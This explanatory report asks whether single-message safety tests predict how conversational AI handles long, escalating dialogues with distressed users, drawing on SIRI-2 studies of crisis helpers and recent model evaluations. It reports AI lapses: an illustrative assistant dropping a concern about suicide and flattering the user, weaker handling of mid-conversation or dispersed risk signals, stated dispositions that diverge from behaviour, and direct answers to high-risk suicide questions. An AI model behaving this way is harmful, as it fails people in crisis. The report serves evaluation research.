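# Do single-question tests predict how conversational AI behaves in long, escalating dialogues?

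## What a single test item is supposed to predict

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude generate each reply with a large language model, using the earlier part of the conversation as context. Developers and outside researchers test how safely these systems respond to people in distress, often by sending one prepared message and scoring the reply. Real conversations can run to hundreds of messages, and a person may disclose or demand more as the conversation continues. Much of the evidence on whether the short tests predict behavior in long conversations comes from suicide prevention and medical triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care), where researchers studied human helpers before they studied language models.

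In the revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), which psychologists wrote for human helpers, respondents rate replies to a person's remark from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). In an invented example, a caller says, "I've stopped putting anything in the calendar. After this month there's nothing to put in it." Helper A replies, "It sounds as if you can't picture yourself being here next month. Are you thinking of killing yourself?" Helper B replies, "Everyone gets months like that. Book something nice to look forward to." *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2025) describes 24 such remarks with two replies each. The score is the sum of the distances between the respondent's ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so lower scores are better.

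Suppose the same remark comes at turn 12 of a conversation with a general-purpose assistant, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The person first asked for help with a letter to end the lease on a flat. At turn 4 they mentioned being awake since three. At turn 7 the assistant asked whether everything was all right, and they said they were fine, just tired, and wanted to finish the letter. At turn 9 they asked for a notice to the neighbours about a cat that needed a new home. The assistant wrote it and complimented them on being so organised. At turn 12 they make the remark about the calendar and ask for a shorter letter. If the assistant then asks about suicide, the person complains at turn 13 about being lectured when they only wanted help with a letter.

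The remark is worded the same in both settings, but in the conversation the assistant must write its own reply instead of rating a pair of replies. The lease, the lost sleep and the cat have changed what the remark probably means. The assistant has also already let one worry drop and praised the preparations, and the person will push back if it changes course.

An *item* is one scripted question, message or case that a respondent answers once and a grader scores on its own. In a *single-turn test*, the model receives one user message and the grader scores its reply. In a *multi-turn test*, the user and model exchange several messages, and the grader scores the replies or the whole dialogue. In an *escalating dialogue*, the signs of risk or the user's demands grow from turn to turn. *Pressure* is whatever pushes a model away from the right reply during a dialogue: rising distress, insistence,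 downplayed symptoms or requests for agreement. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) reports a multi-turn test with escalating dialogues, in which three models held 150 conversations of up to 20 rounds with virtual patients whose problems gradually worsened.

In psychological testing, the *criterion* is the behaviour that a test score is supposed to predict, and *predictive validity* is how well the score predicts it. For a hiring test, the criterion might be job performance, and the usual measure of predictive validity is the correlation between applicants' scores and their supervisors' later ratings. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language-model benchmarks, applies predictive validity to AI and pairs it with ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real-world settings. For the safety tests in this report, the criterion is the AI's behaviour in an escalating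 dialogue.

The question matters in practice because people bring their distress to general-purpose assistants. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 37% had used a chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support their mental health or well-being. Two thirds of those users had turned to a general-purpose product rather than a dedicated mental health app. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share still holds, that would be about 700,000 people a week.

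Developers publish scores for how their models handle such people. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the company's desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. In a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic published single-turn and multi-turn results side by side. The models have since been superseded, but comparing the two kinds of result is still useful.

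| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Appropriate conduct in multi-turn scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |

### Level, rank and case

A reader could want three different forecasts from the middle column of that table, and people often treat them as one.

A forecast of the *level* estimates how often the system will fail. Someone deciding whether to offer an assistant to a million people needs this number. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.1, 2.8% of single replies were inappropriate, against 44% of multi-turn scenarios. Part of the gap may come from the grading, since the multi-turn graders also look at whether the model asks clarifying questions and avoids being overbearing, and the scenarios vary in severity. Even so, the single-turn figure is a poor forecast of the multi-turn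 one. The difficulty of the test cases also affects the failure rate. OpenAI warns in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety document released with a model) that its error rates do not represent average production traffic.

A forecast of *rank* predicts which of two systems is safer, which is what a buyer or regulator comparing products wants to know. In the same table, the single-turn test does better at this, since Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1 in both columns. But it doesn't help rank Opus 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet is a tenth of a point ahead on single messages, while Opus is eight points ahead in the multi-turn scenarios. When every system scores above 97%, a single-turn test has little room to rank them.

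A test can rank models reliably even when their scores on it don't carry over to new data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to compare models. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original recipe, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not about absolute error rates elsewhere. Language models keep a similar but not identical order when tested in conversations instead of on single requests. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Chinese adolescents, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between single-turn and multi-turn scores, where 1 would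 mean an identical order. One model came third on isolated requests and eighth in continuing conversations.

The *case* forecast predicts which scenarios a given system will fail. Developers need it to repair a model, because retraining on scenarios that would have gone well anyway is no use. It is independent of the level forecast. If a model fails ten of 100 scenarios as single messages and a different ten as dialogues, the item test predicts the level perfectly but identifies none of the scenarios that need fixing in dialogue.

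### Six conditions of transfer

Each of these forecasts is an inference from a score to something the testers did not observe, so it needs assumptions as well as the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. They borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's image of a bridge whose spans connect the score to the conclusion. If one span fails, the inference can fail even if the others hold. For the step from item to dialogue, the assumptions are six *conditions of transfer*, which must hold for an item score to carry over.

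1. *The item asks for the same kind of act.* A SIRI-2 item asks for a judgement on replies that somebody else wrote, whereas a person in distress needs the reply itself. McBain and colleagues, who gave the SIRI-2 to three language models, put the reservation in a sentence: "Serving as referee is not the same as active engagement." A single-turn test that collects a free reply meets this condition more nearly, though it still leaves out the acts that take several turns, such as asking a question and using the answer.

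2. *The tested system is the one people use.* Researchers often reach a model through its programming interface, without the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation in its own product. Anthropic leaves the prompt out of its tests on purpose, for a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies, while its public product adds both the prompt and a classifier, a small model that scans conversations and triggers a banner with crisis contacts. The difference is measurable. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn tests alike. Even the name of a model can cover two systems: OpenAI's addendum gives the August and October versions of GPT-5 scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health.

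3. *The answer format does not change the answer.* Some tests use a *forced choice*, which allows only one of a few given options, such as the letters A to D for four degrees of urgency. A model that would have asked a question first, or hedged between two options, has to pick a letter. The score carries over only if the letter agrees with the advice that the model would have given in its own words.

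4. *The facts arrive in the same way.* An item usually delivers everything relevant in one message. In the conversation about the lease the warning signs came at turns 4, 9 and 12, among requests for help with a letter. Peart and colleagues call the two patterns concentrated and dispersed disclosure, and all six models they tested responded more weakly to the dispersed kind.

5. *Earlier turns do not change behaviour.* A single-turn test puts the remark to a model with no history. By turn 12 the model is continuing a text that includes eleven of its own replies, along with whatever pressure the user has applied. Anthropic examined one part of this by handing models real conversations about mental health struggles or self-harm, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, to continue from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%. As the company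 explains it, a model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it.

6. *The criterion dialogue resembles real use, and graders can score it reliably.* This condition concerns the other end of the bridge. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, observe that multi-turn tests tend to settle on five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Graders may also fail to agree about what they read. For *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, clinicians labelled conversations turn by turn, and their agreement came to a kappa of about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the final reply of the same conversations it was 0.64. The researchers withdrew their measurement of turn-by-turn decline.

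The six conditions are demanding, and not every forecast needs all of them in full. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the general point that conditions can be sufficient for an inference without being necessary, and that a more modest claim can rest on weaker ones. If leaving out the system prompt lowers every model's score by five points, the predicted level is wrong but the predicted rank is still right. If spreading the facts over several messages lowers the scores of one developer's models and barely changes another's, the predicted rank is wrong too. A case forecast can still hold when scores drop across all scenarios, but it fails when the change of setting alters which scenarios are hard. Asking whether an item test is "valid" is therefore of limited use, because the answer depends on the forecast and on whether a broken condition affects all systems, or all scenarios, to a similar degree.

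A gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores does not show which condition failed. The average score in *DistressBench* was 0.742 on 299 single-turn tasks and 0.685 on 419 multi-turn tasks. *DistressBench* does not attribute this difference to performance declining over turns, because the two groups contain different tasks, and the longer ones may be harder or scored more strictly. To isolate one condition, an experimenter has to vary it and keep the rest of the test fixed.

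### A worked example with twenty turns

Even if all six conditions hold, converting a per-turn score into a per-dialogue rate also requires knowing how failures are distributed across dialogues. Suppose an assistant gives an acceptable reply with probability 0.98 at every turn, and the testers have measured this figure without error. They still cannot use that figure alone to calculate what share of 20-turn dialogues contain no unacceptable reply.

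If a model succeeds at each turn with probability 0.98 and failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one turn doesn't change the chance of failure at another, its chance of completing twenty turns without a failure is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About one dialogue in three therefore contains at least one failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, uses the general form of this formula, in which a model with success probability p at each step gets through t steps with probability pᵗ. Raising the success rate from 0.98 to 0.99 per turn roughly doubles the number of turns after which half of all dialogues are still free of failure, from about 34 to about 69.

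Independence is an assumption, though, and the per-turn score can't show whether it holds. Suppose 100 dialogues of 20 turns each contain 40 unacceptable replies, or 2% of the total. Those failures could fall in 40 different dialogues, leaving 60 with no failures, or fill two entire dialogues, leaving 98. The share of dialogues with no failures can therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98 for the same per-turn score of 0.98. In general, for dialogues of n turns with a per-turn pass rate of p, this share lies between max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) and p. The range widens quickly with length, and at 50 turns with the same per-turn score, it runs from 0 to 0.98.

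The two extremes also involve different harms. In the first, 40 people each receive one bad reply among 19 good ones, while in the second, two people receive only bad replies throughout. If the assistant notices its lapse and repairs it at the next turn, a developer might reasonably prefer the first, even though it has far fewer spotless dialogues. But for someone in acute danger, a single lapse may be too many. The count of spotless dialogues is a strict criterion, and whether it is the right one depends on the kind of lapse.

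Measurements on long tasks suggest that independence is a poor assumption for language models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, systems that carry out chains of software operations autonomously. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments. If success on each segment were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference may come from the grading, which checked only the last segment of a chain and the earlier steps on which later ones depended. The other likely reason is that a model that copes with the early segments of a task tends to cope with the later ones. Because these are software tasks, the results can't provide a figure for crisis conversations, but they show how inaccurate an estimate that assumes independence can be.

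Clustering can also be harmful, because one error can lead to more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws on experiments in which researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell. In the paper's simple three-state model, an error contaminates the run, which then either recovers or fails. Long-run survival depends mainly on how often the system detects its error and recovers, which a test that ends after one reply cannot measure.

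The same arithmetic applies to the Anthropic table, where Morrin and colleagues infer that the multi-turn scenarios had 15 turns. If each turn independently had the single-turn success rate, Opus 4.1 would pass all 15 turns 65% of the time and Opus 4.5 would do so 81% of the time. The published multi-turn scores are 56% and 86%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not define success as 15 acceptable replies in a row, and few of the 15 messages can have been as stark as the single-turn ones. Still, it shows that a drop of this size could occur without the model's behaviour getting worse from turn to turn, because a long dialogue offers more chances to fail.

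The example has so far assumed that the pass rate stays constant, which favors the item score. An item with no conversation history resembles, at best, the first turn of a dialogue. Suppose the pass rate falls evenly from 0.99 at turn 1 to 0.95 at turn 20, a drop that few testers would notice in a handful of conversations. If failures are independent, the first-turn score would predict that 82% of dialogues contain no failure, but the true share would be 54%.

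## Written tests and live performance in human helpers

Crisis lines depend on volunteers, and the centres that train them need to know whether they can help a suicidal caller. In 1981 MacInnes and Neimeyer introduced a written test to assess this in *Assessing Paraprofessional Competence With the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*. Paraprofessionals, including most crisis line volunteers, do counselling work without a professional qualification. The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI) has 25 items, each with a remark that a suicidal person might make and two possible replies, one of which is more helpful according to theories of crisis intervention. The remarks range from expressions of hopelessness to the disclosure that the person has a gun. In the original version, respondents earn a point each time they choose the more helpful reply.

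### From right answers to distance from experts

*Knowledge of Suicide Intervention Skills* (Royal, 2003), a master's thesis on crisis volunteers and clergy, describes how the test changed. Highly trained people scored so well on the original that further training could barely raise their scores, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. In 1997 Neimeyer and Bonnelle published a revision, the SIRI-2, which keeps the remarks and replies but has respondents rate every reply instead of choosing one. Seven experts on suicide and death rated the same replies, and their average ratings became the standard. The experts did not clearly separate the two replies to item 14, so scorers leave that item out and count the other 48 replies.

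Because the score is a sum of distances, it does not show whether a rating is too high or too low. In an item that McBain and colleagues quote, the person says, "I don't think there's really anyone who cares whether I'm alive or dead." Clinician A replies that the person seems to be feeling pretty isolated, while clinician B asks why they think no one cares about them anymore. As an invented example, suppose the experts' average ratings were +2 for A and −1 for B. One respondent rates A at +3 and B at −2, and another rates A at +2 and B at +1. Both are a total of two points away from the experts, but the first judged both replies correctly and only exaggerated, while the second thought the poor reply was acceptable. The original format would not separate them either, because both prefer A.

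A SIRI-2 total therefore mixes errors of judgement with habits in using the scale, and this has affected evaluations of training. *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory* (Coohey, Neblett and Knox, 2021) describes two evaluations by Shannonhouse and colleagues of a suicide prevention course, which at first found no improvement on the SIRI-2. After the course, trainees who had started with good scores overestimated how helpful or harmful the replies were. The improvement appeared once the evaluators corrected for this statistically.

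The table gives average SIRI-2 scores for five groups. Lower scores are better. The first two averages come from Neimeyer and Bonnelle, as reported in Wheatley's *College Students' Responses to Suicidal Communications* (2000), and the others come from Royal. The last column divides each total by 48.

| Group | Mean SIRI-2 score | Mean distance per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained undergraduates | 70.4 | 1.47 |
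| Master's-level psychology trainees | 47.8 | 1.00 |
| Crisis line volunteers | 47.6 | 0.99 |
| Clergy | 45.6 | 0.95 |
| Graduate students outside counselling | 53.2 | 1.11 |

The gap between the first two groups is what the designers of such a test would hope for. But Royal expected the crisis line volunteers to do best, since they averaged 28 hours of training in suicide intervention, compared with four for the clergy. The clergy scored slightly better, and neither of the other two groups differed significantly from the volunteers. Neither training nor experience correlated consistently with scores. Her groups were small, at 42, 30 and 26 people, and only 37% of the questionnaires came back, so the clergy who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

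### What the scores agree with

The SIRI-2 is reliable in that people who take it twice get similar scores, with a correlation of 0.92 between sittings, compared with 0.79 for the original SIRI. The SIRI-2's internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to different items correlate, was 0.90 before training and 0.93 afterwards, out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for the original.

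Reliability doesn't show that a test measures the right thing, so researchers have mostly checked this by comparing groups. Experienced crisis counsellors scored higher on the original inventory than newer volunteers and psychology students did. Neimeyer, Fortner and Melby found in *Personal and Professional Factors and Suicide Intervention Skills* that counsellors with more training and more experience with suicidal clients scored higher. In another study, 177 student teachers and 26 crisis volunteers took the inventory before and after a training package. Internal consistency was 0.83, the trained teachers improved, and experienced volunteers scored higher than inexperienced ones. The researchers still described the inventory's validity as modest, and its items did not group into the same underlying skills as in earlier work.

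The revised inventory also detects gains that the original misses. When people with advanced training in suicide intervention took both versions before and after a course, only their SIRI-2 scores improved significantly. The inventory can also identify common mistakes. In *The Ten Most Common Errors of Suicide Interventionists*, Neimeyer and Pfeiffer analysed the answers of 121 medical residents and 94 master's-level counsellors. Most were generally competent at choosing the helpful reply, but common errors included offering superficial reassurance, giving advice and doing too little to assess suicidal intent.

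None of these comparisons required a helper to talk to anyone. Training could improve scores by familiarizing people with the replies that crisis trainers recommend, even if they couldn't give those replies on a call.

*Concurrent and Predictive Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory* (Neimeyer and Oppenheimer, 1983) compared the SIRI scores of applicants for volunteer work on a crisis line with their scores on the Counseling Skills Evaluation, a test of general counselling skill, and with ratings made after a personal interview. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.60, so the tests shared about 36% of their variance. Neither test correlated with the ratings.

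This might mean that the tests measure an ability to judge counselling replies that doesn't show in a personal encounter. But an interview differs from a crisis call, and an interviewer may pay attention to warmth, motivation or punctuality rather than to how the volunteer would answer a suicide threat. An inconsistent rating would also hide a real relationship, because the expected correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the SIRI's reliability is 0.79 and the interview rating's is, say, 0.40, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as only 0.28. In a sample of 40 people, that would usually fall short of statistical significance, which requires about 0.31. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that SIRI scores fail to predict conduct on calls. It still counts against the inventory, because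 the interview rating was a criterion outside the tests.

### Observing helpers at work

Tierney (1988), in *Comprehensive evaluation for suicide intervention training*, gave participants in a two-day workshop a written test, the original SIRI, and a live one, a simulated encounter with a suicidal person that independent judges scored. Nineteen participants took both tests before and after the workshop, and another 17 took them only afterwards. Performance in the simulations improved significantly, and participants focused more on suicide itself, but their SIRI scores showed no significant effect. *Suicide intervention training evaluation* (1994) reports the same two results.

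Tierney noted an apparent ceiling effect on the SIRI. If the participants could already choose most of the better replies before the workshop, they must have improved at something else, such as bringing up suicide in a conversation and continuing to discuss it. The results do not mean that written and live performance are unrelated, because group averages can't show whether the people who scored highest on paper also handled the simulation best.

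The SIRI may also have missed the improvement because of the skills it covers rather than because it is a written test. In a discussion of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day course, Coohey and colleagues argue that the inventory includes too many general counselling skills, such as reflective listening, that trainees may already have before the course. They list Tierney's evaluation among three in which the SIRI or SIRI-2 detected no increase in skill.

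They therefore wrote a new test, the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory, with ten client statements and three replies to each. Like the earlier test, it is a questionnaire scored by distance from expert ratings, in this case those of nine national experts. In one comparison, the average distance fell from 21.9 to 15.6 among 20 people who took ASIST, and from 23.4 to 22.2 among 17 people who took a course of the same length without suicide content. A written test can evidently detect the effect of this training if its items cover the skills taught.

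One drawback of matching a test more closely to the course is that trainees can improve their scores by learning which wording the instructors prefer. In the pilot study, five experts disagreed widely about whether a helper should ask, "Have you thought about hurting yourself?" ASIST teaches people to ask directly about suicide, and after the course the largest improvement was on a reply that expressed empathy and then asked the direct question. This is useful to learn, but rating the reply higher doesn't show that a trainee will say it to a caller. Scores may also depend on how well someone reads English. Trainees who did not identify as only White, many of whom spoke English as a second language, had poorer scores after training than trainees who identified as only White. Coohey and colleagues suggest that the English version may not suit such trainees.

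Simulated calls come closer to the work itself. In *Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills*, Jennissen, Schumacher and colleagues assessed 71 trainee telephone counsellors in Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands, 36 after training and 35 before it. Each country had one group that received training and another on a waiting list. Trainees took a standardised emergency call from an actor playing the client, and outside raters scored the recordings. The trained group showed significantly better listening skills.

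The trainees in that study had to find their own words and respond to a person who answered back. The client was standardised, so differences between trainees depended less on who called. However, the trainees may have behaved differently because they knew nobody's life was at risk. The raters also scored listening in general, which is only part of what a suicidal caller needs.

Researchers can avoid the artificial setting by monitoring real calls. Gould and colleagues (2013) did this in a randomised trial of ASIST at 17 crisis centres in the United States. The centres received the training in random order, and monitors listened to 1,507 calls without knowing whether the counsellor had taken the course. According to Coohey and colleagues, trained counsellors did better on four of the 18 skills that the monitors rated. They were more likely to connect a caller's hints with suicidal thoughts,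 to explore reasons for living and ambivalence about dying, and to discuss friends or relatives who could help. By the end of the call, the trained counsellors' callers seemed less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful to the monitors, who did not ask the callers themselves.

Other parts of the calls did not improve. The trained counsellors were no more likely to ask about a caller's current suicide plans or earlier attempts, and the monitors did not rate their interventions as more effective overall. By contrast, trainees who took the same course improved on all ten course skills measured by Coohey and colleagues' written test. The written test may have made the training look more effective than the calls did, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different lists of skills and different people. Gould and colleagues' counsellors also already worked on crisis lines,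 so they probably had less to learn.

To test this directly, researchers would give counsellors the SIRI-2, monitor their later calls and correlate their scores with their performance. Coohey and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research was lacking on whether counsellors with better scores after training are more effective. They also explained that researchers prefer questionnaires because observation takes so much expertise, time and money. A direct study would need about 85 counsellors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. It would also need several calls from each counsellor, because one caller may be much harder to help than the next. A responsible crisis line wouldn't let people with very poor scores answer calls just to provide data, and excluding them would narrow the range of scores and make any correlation harder to detect.

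### Knowing the right reply and giving it

Royal points out that someone who knows a helpful reply may still not help in a crisis. On a call, the helper has to notice a worrying remark among many others, whereas someone taking the SIRI-2 knows in advance that the test is about suicide. The helper must also think of a reply without being shown two candidate replies, say it while anxious, and deal with whatever the caller says next.

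Even two written tests of helping skills can produce unrelated scores. Royal also gave her participants a 13-question multiple-choice test on the signs that a person is at high risk of suicide. Scores on this test had almost no correlation with SIRI-2 scores (−0.04). People who rated replies well were no better at recognising the signs of high risk, although the evidence for the risk test's validity is mixed.

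Anxiety is another possible reason for a gap between knowledge and conduct. Wheatley describes a 1977 experiment in which Cowgell played 83 female college students a taped interview with a troubled young woman. In one of two versions, the woman admitted that she wanted to kill herself. Cowgell stopped the tape at intervals, and the students replied as if they were speaking to her. Those who heard the suicide threat became more anxious than the others, but they were just as able to plan how to help and more likely to use the words "death" or "suicide". Some nevertheless denied the threat and carried on as if nothing had happened, or were too shocked to grasp the danger. An average written score would not identify the people who react this way.

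Recognising danger doesn't necessarily give people the confidence to act either. In a 1990 survey of 1,131 first-year students by Lawrence and Ureda, which Wheatley also describes, the students could tell suicidal behaviour from other behaviour, but only 20% felt capable of confronting a suicidal friend directly. Many also didn't know what to say, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

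Wheatley's own experiment suggests that the emotional side of a conversation is hard to reproduce on paper. She asked some students to imagine how the suicidal person was feeling before they took the SIRI-2, and asked others to attend only to the information in the remarks. A third group received no such instruction. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly across the 158 students whose answers she analysed. The written instructions may have been too weak to change how the students felt, or may have changed their feelings without changing their ratings, but either way the students did not have to speak to someone who might die.

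Researchers don't always separate knowledge from conduct when they describe the test. *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* presents the SIRI-2 as a measure of health professionals' knowledge of appropriate responses, which fits the task, since respondents only rate replies. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Virtual Simulation to Train Nursing Students*, a trial of training in suicide risk assessment, uses a French version to assess interpersonal skills in managing suicidal crises, although its participants do the same task. Both trials use shortened versions, with five remarks in the first and 15 in the second, so their total scores can't be compared with those in the table above.

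It was still reasonable to expect written scores to predict something about human helpers, because the person who fills in the questionnaire later answers the phone with much the same memory, temperament and way of talking to people in distress. A volunteer who sees nothing wrong with superficial reassurance will probably offer it to callers, but one who rejects it on paper may still offer it when a caller starts to cry. A poor score may therefore predict conduct better than a good one, though the studies of crisis counsellors described here do not test this.

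The high correlation between repeated SIRI-2 scores supports part of this reasoning, because it shows that the test measures something fairly stable in a person. It does not show that this stable quality also shapes what the person says on a call. Using McBain and colleagues' scores to predict how language models reply requires a similar assumption, that whatever leads a model to rate replies well also shapes the replies it writes.

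## Giving the same items to a language model

In June and July 2024, McBain and colleagues gave the SIRI-2 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three team members opened separate accounts and entered the original instructions with one item at a time, without adding examples or other guidance. For each model, the team averaged the three sets of ratings and compared them with the expert panel's. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the scores are now useful mainly as an example of how to read such a result.

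| Model | SIRI-2 total (lower is better) | Mean distance per reply | Mean difference from experts | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | 0.76 | +0.61 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 0.95 | +0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | 1.14 | +0.73 | 0.73 |

The lowest possible total is 12.9, probably because respondents give whole numbers while the experts' averages are fractions. All three models rated the replies as more appropriate on average than the experts did, although McBain and colleagues had expected the models to differ from the experts in no consistent direction. The experts' average rating was −0.20, while the models' averages ranged from 0.41 for Claude to 0.67 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did.

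### Matching a counsellor's total

McBain and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score as roughly equivalent to that of master's-level counsellors, who averaged 54.7 before training and 41.0 after it. Wheatley's figure for master's-level trainees, 47.8, is halfway between the two. Claude's total was better than the average of every human group on McBain and colleagues' list. They compare Gemini's 54.5 to the 52.9 averaged by untrained school staff, but more flattering comparisons were also possible, because hospital nurses in Belgium averaged 54.4, the counsellors before training 54.7, and psychiatrists in Italy 55.7. General practitioners averaged 51.1 in Belgium and 91.1 in Italy, so a respondent's profession is a poor guide to the score.

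The same total score can also come from different mistakes. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the experts' by an average of 0.95 points and were on average 0.87 points higher, so about 95% of its total distance came from ratings that were too high. The share was about 90% for Claude and 82% for Gemini. A counsellor who also scores 45.7 may have rated some replies too harshly and others too leniently.

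It is unclear how this leniency would affect a user. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.93 and Claude's at 0.96, so their bias could partly come from how they use the scale. But among the 47 replies on which the experts differed, 5 of Claude's ratings, 9 of GPT-4o's and 17 of Gemini's were more than 1.96 standard deviations from the experts' average.

Even identical ratings on all 48 replies would not show that a model can do a counsellor's work. A supervisor who sees a new counsellor's score can assume many abilities that the test did not measure, such as remembering what a caller said ten minutes ago and noticing when the caller avoids a question. Counsellors usually gain these abilities through the same training and experience that improve SIRI-2 scores. A language model may have learned to rate replies without gaining these other abilities.

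### Rating, stating and writing

Besides rating replies and writing their own, respondents can say what they would do, for example by agreeing with the statement "I ask people directly whether they are thinking of suicide."

Models that rate replies as well as counsellors do may still write worse replies than counsellors. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which Moore and colleagues gave models and sixteen therapists short accounts of people with mental health symptoms. In one, a user who has lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York. The models' replies were inappropriate in at least 20% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the therapists. The study's items differed from those in the SIRI-2, so the change from rating to writing may not explain the weaker result. But in controlled studies that Peart and colleagues cite, people rated AI replies as more empathetic than human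 ones and more supportive than therapists' answers.

A model that rates replies poorly can also write comparatively good ones. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) sent eight models 1,308 messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the worst SIRI-2 total of the three models McBain and colleagues tested, but 85.7% of its replies here were judged suitable, compared with 64.1% for the next best model. Li and colleagues did not test Claude or the full version of GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether the three models would rank differently on this task. Still, Gemini's SIRI-2 score alone would have been a poor reason to expect unsuitable replies from it.

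In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared what models state about themselves with what they write. They collected 260 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 161 that could describe how a chatbot gives advice. For example, they turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes. From each statement they generated 16 situational judgement tests, which are short scenarios with a choice between two actions, here one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three annotators checked every scenario, and ten people chose the better action in each of the 2,357 that remained.

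The researchers asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. The models also answered the scenarios in their own words, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each answer to one of the two actions. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. The models' ratings on a trait also often failed to predict how they ranked on that trait in the scenarios.

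The failure to predict rank is the stronger evidence, because a rating below 4 and a share above 50% are on different scales and a model could have both without contradicting itself. The comparison left out every scenario in which 70% or more of the people agreed, because a model may follow an obvious social norm whatever its usual tendency. A suicidal crisis often has an accepted response, such as asking directly about suicide, so models' statements may match their replies more closely there. But when 80% to 90% of people preferred one action, even frontier models recommended the other in 15% to 20% of scenarios. In one scenario, 90% of people thought that a manager should hide their fear of layoffs from a panicked team, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

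The answers to the scenarios are still replies to single messages, and the prompt encouraged the models to commit to one action. Taubenfeld and colleagues expect the tendencies they measured to persist in longer conversations, based on research on bias in language models, but they did not test this. They also cite a study in which Zou and colleagues gave chatbots different personalities and had people talk to them. The chatbots' questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with those people's impressions of them.

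### The choice of items

People also ask chatbots factual questions about suicide, and some of the answers could help a person harm themselves. McBain's team wrote 30 suicide-related questions for a second study, as Petrova reported in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (2025). Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of answering each one directly, from very low for statistics to very high for instructions. In late 2024, the team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. They classed a reply as direct if it gave specific information related to the question, and as nondirect if it refused, deflected or stayed general.

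None of the chatbots answered a very-high-risk question directly. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also answered only 25% of the very-low-risk questions directly, compared with 100% for the other two. A test of only high-risk questions would therefore have ranked Gemini as the safest of the three, while a test of only very-low-risk questions would have ranked it as the least helpful. Gemini had come last on the SIRI-2, which measures something different, a few months earlier, although the version of Gemini may have changed in between.

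Results also vary between questions with the same risk rating. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026. GPT-5.3 received each of the five high-risk questions 100 times through the programming interface. It never answered one of them directly, and it answered the other four directly 43, 70, 94 and 100 times. A shorter test with a single high-risk question could have produced any of these results.

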